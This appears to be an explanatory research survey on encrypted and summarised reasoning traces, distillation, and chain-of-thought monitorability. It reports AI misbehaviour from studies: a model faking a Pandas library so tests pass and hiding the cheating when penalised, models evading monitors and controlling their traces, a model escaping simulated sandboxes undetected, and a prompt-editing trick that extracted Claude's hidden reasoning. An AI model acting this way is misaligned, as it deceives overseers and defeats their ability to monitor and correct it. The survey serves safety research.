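Anthropic prefers to leave the original prompt alone and add the new policy in a system message after turn two, so that both blocks pass. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains that Claude treats such a message as an instruction from the developer rather than as ordinary text from the user. But the old 30-day rule stays in the conversation, so the new message has to make clear that it replaces that rule.

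On GPT-6.2, the result would depend on where the shop had put its policy. If the policy was in a developer message at the start of the conversation, editing it would cause OpenAI to remove both pieces of reasoning. If it was in the "instructions" field, editing it would leave the earlier conversation untouched, because from GPT-6.2 onward OpenAI places that field after the conversation. This placement also means that OpenAI charges the full input rate for the instructions on every request.

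Private information is harder to deal with. If the customer typed a card number in the first turn, the shop could delete it from the visible message, but Claude may have repeated it in its reasoning blocks, which the shop can't read or edit. Anthropic therefore tells developers who remove secrets or personal data to remove every later reasoning block too.

### Encrypted compaction

Compaction helps when a conversation outgrows the model's context window or becomes slow and expensive to resend. A developer can ask a model to summarize the old messages, then send the summary in their place. If a user has spent an hour planning a holiday, the summary might record that they want five days in Kyoto in April, have booked a hotel near the station and can't eat shellfish. The developer can correct the summary if the user wants six days. The developer can also delete the dietary detail, show the summary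 to the user for approval, or give it to another company's model.

OpenAI's version of compaction produces an encrypted item that carries forward important information and reasoning in fewer tokens. OpenAI describes the item as opaque and "not intended to be human-interpretable". In one of its code samples, a user asks for help planning a trip to Kyoto, the developer compacts the conversation, and the next message asks which city the trip is to. The developer doesn't resend the original request separately, so the model has to find the answer in the compacted conversation.

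Developers can set a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens, at which OpenAI's servers compact the conversation automatically, or they can request compaction at a particular moment. They can also send the conversation to a separate service that returns a shorter version to use in the next request. That version may include some original messages alongside the encrypted item, and OpenAI tells developers not to trim it.

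If a developer has added a tool during the conversation, automatic compaction also saves the tool's definition inside the encrypted item. The model can then use the tool in later turns, even though the definition no longer appears in the conversation's readable text. Manually triggered compaction doesn't preserve these definitions, so the developer has to supply them again.

Anthropic's method is closer to an ordinary summary. When a conversation passes a chosen length, Claude writes a summary and places it in a compaction block, as AWS's *Compaction* describes. On later requests, the API drops everything before that block. Developers can also request a summary at any time or write their own summariser, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

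Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly offers both summaries and "native" compaction, in which the provider compresses the conversation into its own format. The choice may matter to people testing a model, because if the model does something strange after a summary, they can check whether the summary left out a crucial instruction. If the compacted conversation is encrypted, they can only compare the original conversation with what the model did next.

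The encrypted item has one advantage over a developer's summary. It can preserve parts of the raw reasoning that the developer has never seen, such as an approach the model tried and rejected.

The prefix check gives developers another reason to let the provider handle compaction, the summarising of older parts of a conversation. Many programs do this themselves and keep the last few turns, including their reasoning, word for word. On Claude models with the check, the reasoning blocks in those turns then fail because the messages before them have changed. Compaction on Anthropic's servers never triggers the check. Developers can still write the summary themselves, but they must then drop the encrypted reasoning from the turns that follow it.

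## Why do providers withhold raw reasoning, and how good are the reasons?

Providers have a real reason to guard full reasoning traces, because the traces help rivals train their own models, but hiding them gives only partial protection. The other reasons providers give are better arguments for filtering the traces, or for not training on them, than for withholding them from every customer.

### OpenAI's explanation for o1

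When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it explained why it was hiding the model's raw reasoning from users. It hoped to monitor the model by reading this reasoning, for instance to spot signs that the model was manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that this would work only if the model could write freely, so the company couldn't train the reasoning to follow its policies or suit users' preferences. The resulting reasoning might be "unaligned", and OpenAI didn't want to show it directly to users. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage, but didn't say how much these two reasons had mattered.

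OpenAI admitted that withholding the raw reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning in its answer. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison still found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't see.

OpenAI could monitor the traces and still let customers read them. The case for hiding them therefore depends on the worry about what happens when the public sees text that nobody has cleaned up.

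Another part of the same announcement seems to conflict with this argument. OpenAI reported that it had built its policies for the model's behaviour into the chain of thought, and that this made the model safer. On a harder set of harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 71% with GPT-4o to 93% with an early version of o1. But OpenAI also said that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to reason about the policies but never scored the reasoning on whether it followed them, though OpenAI did not explain this in the announcement.

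User experience is the easiest of these reasons to accept and to accommodate. Ronacher regrets that companies hide their traces, but concedes that the ones he can read in open-weight models are often long and confusing. He thinks this is probably a good reason to separate them from what users normally see. A provider could do that by hiding traces by default and letting developers switch them on.

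### Does hiding traces stop distillation?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The training software gives the student a question and the teacher's response, then adjusts the student's parameters to make it more likely to write that response, token by token. For example, if the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the student can learn to imitate the three lines of division if the response includes them, but has to work out the method itself if the response is just "21".

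Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much difference this makes. They used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher because its traces are public. They trained one of their students, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different parts of R1's output, then tested it on competition mathematics (MATH500) and a mixture of physics, chemistry and mathematics (JEEBench).

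| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| Reconstructed traces and answers | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| Real traces and answers | 72.2% | 43.7% |

The student scored twice as high on JEEBench when trained on the real traces as it did with answers alone. Training on answers alone made it worse than it was before. This is good evidence for the providers' worry, and it suggests that a summary is of little use to someone who trains a model on it directly.

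Reconstructed traces are the problem for providers. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the full reasoning of a weak open-weight model, whose traces anyone can read, from its questions, summaries and answers. They then gave the trained model R1's summaries and answers, and it wrote plausible traces. These were not R1's real reasoning, but a student model trained on them closed about two thirds of the gap on JEEBench between training on answers and training on real traces. Even without summaries, the student reached 29.7%.

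The method is also cheap. Collecting 10,000 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its traces, cost about $173. But the student models in these experiments were small, and the gains did not extend reliably to programming. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got worse at a coding test even when it trained on R1's real traces. The results therefore don't show how much a leading laboratory would gain from a rival's reasoning.

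There is some evidence that such laboratories want it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

- DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.
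- Moonshot AI accounted for over 3.4 million, and in a later phase tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.
- MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, aimed at programming and the use of tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It didn't publish enough for outsiders to check the attribution. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, placed the accusations within a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models.

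If the figures are right, reasoning is worth stealing, but hiding it offers limited protection. Anthropic had replaced raw traces with summaries nine months before it published these figures, and DeepSeek's request for imagined reasoning looks like a way around that. Most of the traffic was aimed at skills that show up in visible output, such as Claude's code and tool calls, which hiding the reasoning does less to protect.

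Anthropic has since explained one way distillers obtained Claude's raw reasoning. A user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block and get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it, so the company introduced the prefix check. Besides the commercial argument, Anthropic makes a safety argument that a model trained on stolen reasoning can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards built against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

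### What open-weight models do to the argument

A company that wants reasoning traces to train on can use DeepSeek's rather than steal another provider's. Cerebras, which hosts other companies' models, can return the raw reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss and the newer GLM 5.3 Flash.

In Zhang and colleagues' test on GPT-5.4 mini, the Qwen student scored 43.7% on JEEBench whether it trained on traces reconstructed from that model's output or on R1's public traces. On MATH500 it did slightly better with the reconstructed traces. The Llama student did better with R1's traces on both tests. R1 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, so a distiller who already had R1's traces gained little by reconstructing the hidden ones.

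The distillation argument is strongest for a provider's newest and most capable models, because secrecy may help preserve their lead over open-weight ones. It is much weaker for a small, cheap model that open-weight models have already matched, yet OpenAI also hides the reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini.

The history of R1 raises a similar doubt. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay critical of hidden reasoning, recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to make R1. But OpenAI had hidden o1's raw traces since its launch. Either hiding them wasn't enough to stop DeepSeek, or DeepSeek built a strong reasoning model without them.

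A provider could also publish a version of the trace that people can follow but that makes poor training material. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, rewrite a trace by removing the model's self-talk and reordering its intermediate conclusions. They found that this consistently disrupted distillation in student models of different sizes, and they argue that summaries deprive users of information. Zhang and colleagues object that a distiller can ignore any published trace and reconstruct one from the answer, but a distiller can also do this when the provider publishes no trace. The more serious risk, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, is that a rewritten trace would give a reconstruction model much more information than a summary does.

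### Would publishing traces teach models to hide things?

Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader looks only at the result, training does not directly reward reasoning that looks good. If the grader also penalises objectionable reasoning, the model can improve its score either by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it is doing.

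In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested which of these would happen. They gave a reasoning model programming tasks and had GPT-4o read its traces for signs of cheating. The model cheated many times. In one case, according to The Decoder, it was supposed to work around a software library called Pandas. Instead, it built a fake version that did nothing, then put such fakes into 19 project files until all the tests passed. The traces often revealed the cheating with phrases like "Let's hack".

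The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever such thoughts appeared in its trace. Futurism's *Preeminent Prevaricators* reported that the model kept cheating, but the monitor could no longer detect it because the penalty had removed the evidence from the trace.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) connect this result to the publication of reasoning traces. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They write that users who can read traces could notice and report problems. But they warn that visible traces could put a company under significant pressure to train them to "look safe" and to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. A screenshot of a chatbot considering whether to deceive a customer would be bad publicity even if its answer was honest. They make no recommendation either way.

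Publishing a trace does no damage by itself, because it doesn't change the model. The damage happens only if the company responds by training on the trace, and it can choose not to. Anyone can read the reasoning of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on that reasoning so that developers and researchers could monitor it.

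A company can also shape a model's reasoning without meaning to, which is less obvious and harder to prevent. If people can see the reasoning while they rate the model's answers, their opinion of it can affect the ratings, and training on those ratings will then shape the reasoning. The company could avoid this by collecting ratings only from people who haven't seen the reasoning, but that takes some discipline.

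Withholding raw reasoning from users doesn't guarantee that a provider will keep it from graders during training, either. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is chain of thought, RL is reinforcement learning), OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had broken its own policy by letting graders see the reasoning in some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out subtler effects.

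Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the work before publication, mostly agreed. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that the affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and that access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the scores. But the reviewer describes a case that OpenAI's published evidence would miss. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader penalised it only then. The model might learn never to mention it, while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

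Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, smaller one had also affected Opus 4.6. These errors did not result from customers demanding nicer traces.

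These accidents may not be the main threat. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write agreeable answers can also change its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that this effect, more than the accidental grading, is why Anthropic's models seem to put less of their thinking into their traces than OpenAI's do. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of reasoning that is harder to monitor. All of these can happen whether the traces are public or private.

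Some of the damage may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a trace to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately damaged, including by direct pressure from a monitor. If it works on the largest commercial models, a company that gave in to pressure could recover some of the monitorability it lost. Secrecy may also protect less than it did in 2024, since *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than earlier models.

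The danger that Baker and colleagues found is real, but it calls for a rule against training on traces, and a company can adopt that rule and still publish them. Hiding the traces removes one temptation to break the rule but also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that the reasoning has become suspiciously bland.

### Harmful and confidential material

A model may work through a request before it decides to refuse. If someone asks how to make a poison, the answer might be a one-sentence refusal while the trace contains a good deal of chemistry. Traces can also include remarks that the model would never make to a customer. In tests of open-weight models, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models often acknowledged in their traces that a misleading hint had influenced them. In 55.4% of those cases, the answer alone did not reveal the influence.

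The developer's instructions can also appear in the reasoning. Suppose the bicycle shop tells its assistant to offer a 10% discount only to customers who threaten to go elsewhere. When a customer asks about prices, the model may repeat that rule in its reasoning but leave it out of the reply. A customer who could read the trace would learn that threatening to leave gets the discount.

On the day it released gpt-oss, OpenAI published a guide for developers on handling the raw chain of thought. It told them not to show raw traces to end users, because the traces may contain harmful content or reveal information the developer didn't intend to share, such as rules in the model's instructions. The model card is slightly less strict, advising against showing traces without further filtering, moderation or summarising.

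This is sensible advice, but it assumes that the developer has the trace. OpenAI gave developers the raw text and trusted them to decide what their users should see. The shop already knows its own discount rule, so hiding the trace from the shop does not protect that rule. A provider might want to hide its own instructions, but Matthew Green concluded in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic adds a system prompt to requests made through its API. Their consumer apps do have system prompts.

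The risk of revealing dangerous knowledge is a better reason to withhold reasoning from developers, because a developer may be the person trying to make a poison. But it doesn't require a provider to withhold all of the reasoning. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic withheld only the rare passages it considered potentially harmful. Any filter will miss some passages, and a missed passage becomes more harmful as models become more capable. That might justify hiding all of a model's reasoning about virology, but it hardly justifies hiding its reasoning about a failed login test.

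Withholding the text doesn't make secrets entirely safe either. Green gave a model a secret string of ones and zeros and told it never to reveal them. He asked it to do a short calculation if a particular digit was 0 and a very long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but he could work out the digit from the size of the encrypted block, or just from how long the model took to reply.

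### How much of it is commercial?

In 2024, OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for withholding raw reasoning. Critics argue about how much weight that reason should have. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that lawyers, doctors and software companies bear the risk when they rely on an answer they can't inspect, while the provider benefits from secrecy. It argues that competition shouldn't override the disclosure that public trust requires. Competition can also encourage disclosure. The essay describes R1's visible reasoning as a hugely popular feature that put pressure on Western companies to open up theirs.

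A provider can properly protect an expensive product from copying. But preventing distillation is largely the same as protecting market position, so sincere concern about one looks just like concern about the other. A provider's choices in particular cases reveal more about its motives than its statements do.

The gpt-oss release is the most useful case. OpenAI trained those models with techniques similar to the ones it used for o3 and published their full reasoning without cleaning it up. Concerns about harmful content and future training pressure did not prevent this. The larger model came close to o4-mini on OpenAI's main tests, so it revealed less than the company's best model would have. This fits a commercial explanation well, but it isn't conclusive, because anyone who releases a model's parameters cannot hide its reasoning, and OpenAI may have thought the benefits to researchers were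 worth the risk.

Older models offer another test of the distillation argument. Once open-weight models have overtaken a closed model, competitors gain little from training on its traces. A provider worried mainly about distillation could then release them, perhaps after filtering out dangerous passages. If it refused, it would need some other reason, such as fear of embarrassment or of exposing training methods it still uses.

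Refusing access to customers it had every reason to trust would also weaken a provider's claim that it withholds raw reasoning to prevent distillation. A hospital with a contract, a known address and a few thousand requests a month is very different from a network of 20,000 fake accounts. The claim would also be harder to defend if the provider turned away a safety researcher willing to accept the same restrictions as the hospital. Anthropic's 2025 offer of raw traces through its sales team fits a concern about anonymous copying.

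A provider's willingness to publish bad results is a sign that its concern for monitoring is sincere. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting both the accidental grading and the decline in Astra's monitorability. But when Redwood tried to judge whether the accidental grading had done any harm, the most important missing fact was how much reinforcement learning the models had gone through. OpenAI had left that figure out because it was commercially sensitive.

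## What does a user learn from reading the reasoning?

A raw trace can show a developer where a task went wrong, and it often contains clues that the answer leaves out. But it isn't a full account of what produced the answer, and people are poor at judging which parts of it mattered. Newer models can also do more of their work without writing it down.

### Debugging Gemini without the trace

In 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning traces, which developers had been using, with summaries. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on Google's forum, one developer complained that Google hadn't documented the change and that the raw reasoning now remained only as an encrypted block attached to tool calls. The main protest thread had at least 105 replies when this was posted.

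The complaints were mostly practical. One developer quoted by VentureBeat described having to guess why the model had failed, then getting stuck in "incredibly frustrating, repetitive loops" while trying to fix the problem.

Suppose a travel assistant books a hotel for the wrong night. The model may have misread "next Friday", the booking tool may have returned an old date, or two of the developer's instructions may have conflicted. If the model wrote in its reasoning that next Friday was the 12th, the developer knows where to start. A summary such as "checked the dates and searched for rooms" would not show which of the three faults occurred.

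Logan Kilpatrick, the Google manager who answered the complaints, called the change "purely cosmetic", meaning that it did not affect the model's performance. He presented the summaries as a first step towards giving developers some reasoning through the API, which then gave them none. He also said Google could explore bringing raw traces back to AI Studio, and that he could imagine them becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems. In September 2026, Google's API still offered only summaries.

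Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, doubted that users had lost so much. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek's R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He compared a summary to a teacher's explanation of a problem that took the teacher many false starts to solve. The teacher explains it in whatever way helps the class, so the explanation may be excellent without recording how the teacher solved the problem.

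The developers and Kambhampati were largely talking about different uses of the reasoning trace. A developer needs it to suggest a possible cause of an error, which can then be tested. If the trace gives next Friday's date as the 12th, the developer can spell out the correct date in the prompt and run the task again. If the booking then comes out right, the trace helped find the problem. A job applicant rejected by a screening product can't rerun anything, so the applicant would need the trace to be a complete and true account of the decision. Researchers have found plenty of evidence against that far stronger claim.

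### Planting a hint

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check the trace for an acknowledgment of the hint's influence.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026) ran a much larger version of the test in *Lie to Me*, with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions of at least undergraduate difficulty and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, at 89.9%, while ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had a rate of 39.7%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge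 the hints more often.

The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the prompt told the model about the wrong option | Influenced cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
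| Someone had taken it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The rise from 39% to 69.7% is not evidence of progress, because Young also tested R1 and got 74.8%, nearly twice the 2025 figure for the same model. Young's hints were blunter, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the two studies may have counted acknowledgements differently.

It is hard to count how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which also accepted traces that merely contained telltale phrases, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases they didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their choice.

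That is a serious failure for someone who wants an explanation, but much less serious for someone looking for a lead, because the trace mentions the professor and the reader can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes. The answers were far less useful. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 93% of traces and none of the answers mentioned it.

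If a trace doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that it didn't affect the answer. Young cites an earlier test of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Chen's group found that models trained with rewards for exploiting hints mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

These findings all come from artificial questions with one planted influence. Young's results also cover only open-weight models, and outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment on the newest closed models because it requires the raw trace.

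### Useful without being complete

Researchers who want to catch dangerous behaviour have mostly stopped asking for perfect faithfulness. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accepts that a reasoning trace may misrepresent some of what led to an answer. Monitoring depends on whether a reader can tell from the trace what the model used it to think about. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow the trace and whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. A trace could score well on both measures and still omit an influence on the answer, such as a tendency to agree with a professor.

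Traces do well by this weaker standard. When OpenAI compared ways of monitoring its models, monitors given only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors given the trace. Longer traces were also easier to monitor. A reader who saw "Let's hack" in OpenAI's programming experiment could catch the cheating without knowing everything that had led to it.

The findings therefore support treating a trace as useful evidence but not as a full explanation. A user learns much more from a trace that reveals a problem, such as the model writing that it couldn't open a file and will assume the contents, than from one that shows no problems.

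### Models that need less scratch work

How useful traces remain depends partly on how much of their reasoning models still have to write down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

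One test gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The hardest problem that any earlier model solved would take such a student about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the length of task Astra gets right half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were nearly too easy to give a firm figure. The same researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

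A model may be able to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 without writing anything. If it writes out three lines of division anyway, a reader can't tell whether those lines produced the answer or simply accompany it.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning models struggled to control their traces even when told they were being monitored. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack quoted OpenAI's description of short traces that "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", but these came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model about the monitoring or instructed it to evade detection, not from ordinary use.

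AISI's findings also call for caution. When its researchers told models to keep certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one trace that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents write noticeably less when they know they are being monitored.

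If traces become less informative, people can monitor a model's actions instead. AISI tested this by telling models to break out of simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

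In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues measured how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. They found that a model can do more without written reasoning when its underlying model is better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the written reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to do more without written reasoning, and asks every leading laboratory to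 publish its own figures.

The training that makes a model better at its job also makes it less reliant on its trace, which is a problem for providers. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted by The Stack, said that trace monitoring "has no good substitute now". Still, the training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* helped monitors predict unsafe responses, even in models whose traces nobody had damaged beforehand. AISI also still considers monitoring useful when bad behaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. For now, developers may be affected less than safety researchers, because the jobs they most need to debug tend to be long, and the model probably still has to write a lot down to do them.

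### What people make of a trace

Most of the monitors in these studies are other AI models. Human readers do worse than one might expect.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They took reasoning by R1 and Qwen3-32B on easy school arithmetic, deleted one sentence, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed people four earlier sentences and asked which one had influenced the later sentence.

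The 80 participants, all with degrees, answered 50 questions each and got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%, and neither a scientific background nor extra time helped. Even when at least half the participants chose the same sentence, which happened on 25 questions, that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better on R1's reasoning (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%).

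In one test question, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model at some point writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though a reader might well pick the earlier sentence that gives the sprint length. Deleting the filler changed the model's next sentence, whereas deleting one mention of the length lost no information because the original question also gave it.

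That is good evidence that a trace doesn't work like a human argument, where a conclusion depends on the premises before it. It is weaker evidence about whether a trace is useful for debugging, because someone checking whether the model misread a date doesn't need to know which sentence caused which.

Debugging a reasoning trace is still difficult in practice. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors found long traces repetitive and badly organised, and several couldn't follow the path from premises to conclusion once the model began correcting itself. They resorted to searching the web or relying on what they already knew.

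Reading a trace might also make people trust an answer more without making them better at judging whether it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on 125 high-school graduates in five groups of 25, which differed in what came with the answers. Each participant saw eight hard science and mathematics problems with R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

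| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

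In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the trace accepted many more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. The trace therefore seems to have improved their judgement overall without helping them catch mistakes. Palod and colleagues draw a less favourable conclusion, that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The overall improvement is uncertain, though, because it amounts to about 13 judgements out of 200, and the main results don't include a test of whether chance could explain it.

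When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a decent warning sign of a wrong answer, and tidying it up could remove the warning. Participants also rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer far more often than the trace (83.0% against 56.5%), although another model wrote that argument after R1 had answered.

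*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) points to another risk, that people stop contributing knowledge the AI lacks. Its participants read a rewritten version of Gemini's reasoning. The researchers considered the original too long, so they had a model turn it into three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the thinking were still going on. The result therefore applies better to polished text presented as reasoning than to raw traces.

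### What a summary leaves out

Checking the accuracy of a provider's summary, which a second model writes, requires the raw trace, so outsiders have measured very little.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) makes a rare comparison between hidden reasoning recovered from Claude models and the summaries that Anthropic displays, using problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition. The summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning. One described only the end of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and contained no mathematics. The researchers thought faults like this were consistent with a weaker model summarising a stronger one's work. They deliberately looked for bad cases, so their examples don't show how often summaries go wrong.

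In 9 of the 18 traces examined from Claude's Opus models, the model stated the answer before deriving it. It may have remembered a published problem or worked out the answer without writing down the steps. In both cases, the derivation looks more like a check or a justification than the source of the answer. A summary that reported only the derivation would not show that the answer came first, even if it got every step right.

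In a study by Palod and colleagues, summaries did slightly better than no explanation and slightly worse than the raw trace. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, 51.8% of judgements were correct with a summary and 61.7% with the trace, though these subgroups were small. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries from R1's reasoning, so the result may not apply to those that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI provide.

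The harm from an omission depends on what the summary leaves out. If it drops two failed attempts at an equation, the user has probably lost nothing. Suppose instead that an accountant asks a model to check a scanned invoice. The model can't make out the date, writes that it will assume March, and approves the payment. A summary might report that the model compared the date, amount and supplier with the purchase order. The accountant would then have no reason to check the date.

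## What happens to a model's work when its reasoning is edited or discarded?

A model that loses its earlier reasoning partway through a task usually does worse, although on some tasks keeping the old reasoning hurts its performance. Correcting a bad step inside the reasoning tends to work better than pointing out the mistake in a message, provided the user also removes anything the model based on that step. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because many of these experiments require researchers to read and change the reasoning.

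### Losing the thread

A model debugging a booking system might rule out the database, suspect that the server's clock is an hour off, and run a command to check. The command returns only a time, 14:02. The model can use its earlier reasoning to compare that time with the one it expected, but if that reasoning has been discarded, it sees only the command and the time, and may start again with the database.

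MiniMax (2025) measured how discarding reasoning affects its model M2. The company had noticed that many developers were accidentally dropping M2's reasoning, largely because OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send it back to the model.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score with reasoning kept | Score with reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | Help a customer, using tools | 87 | 64 |
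| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that take several steps and tools | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Research questions | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 |

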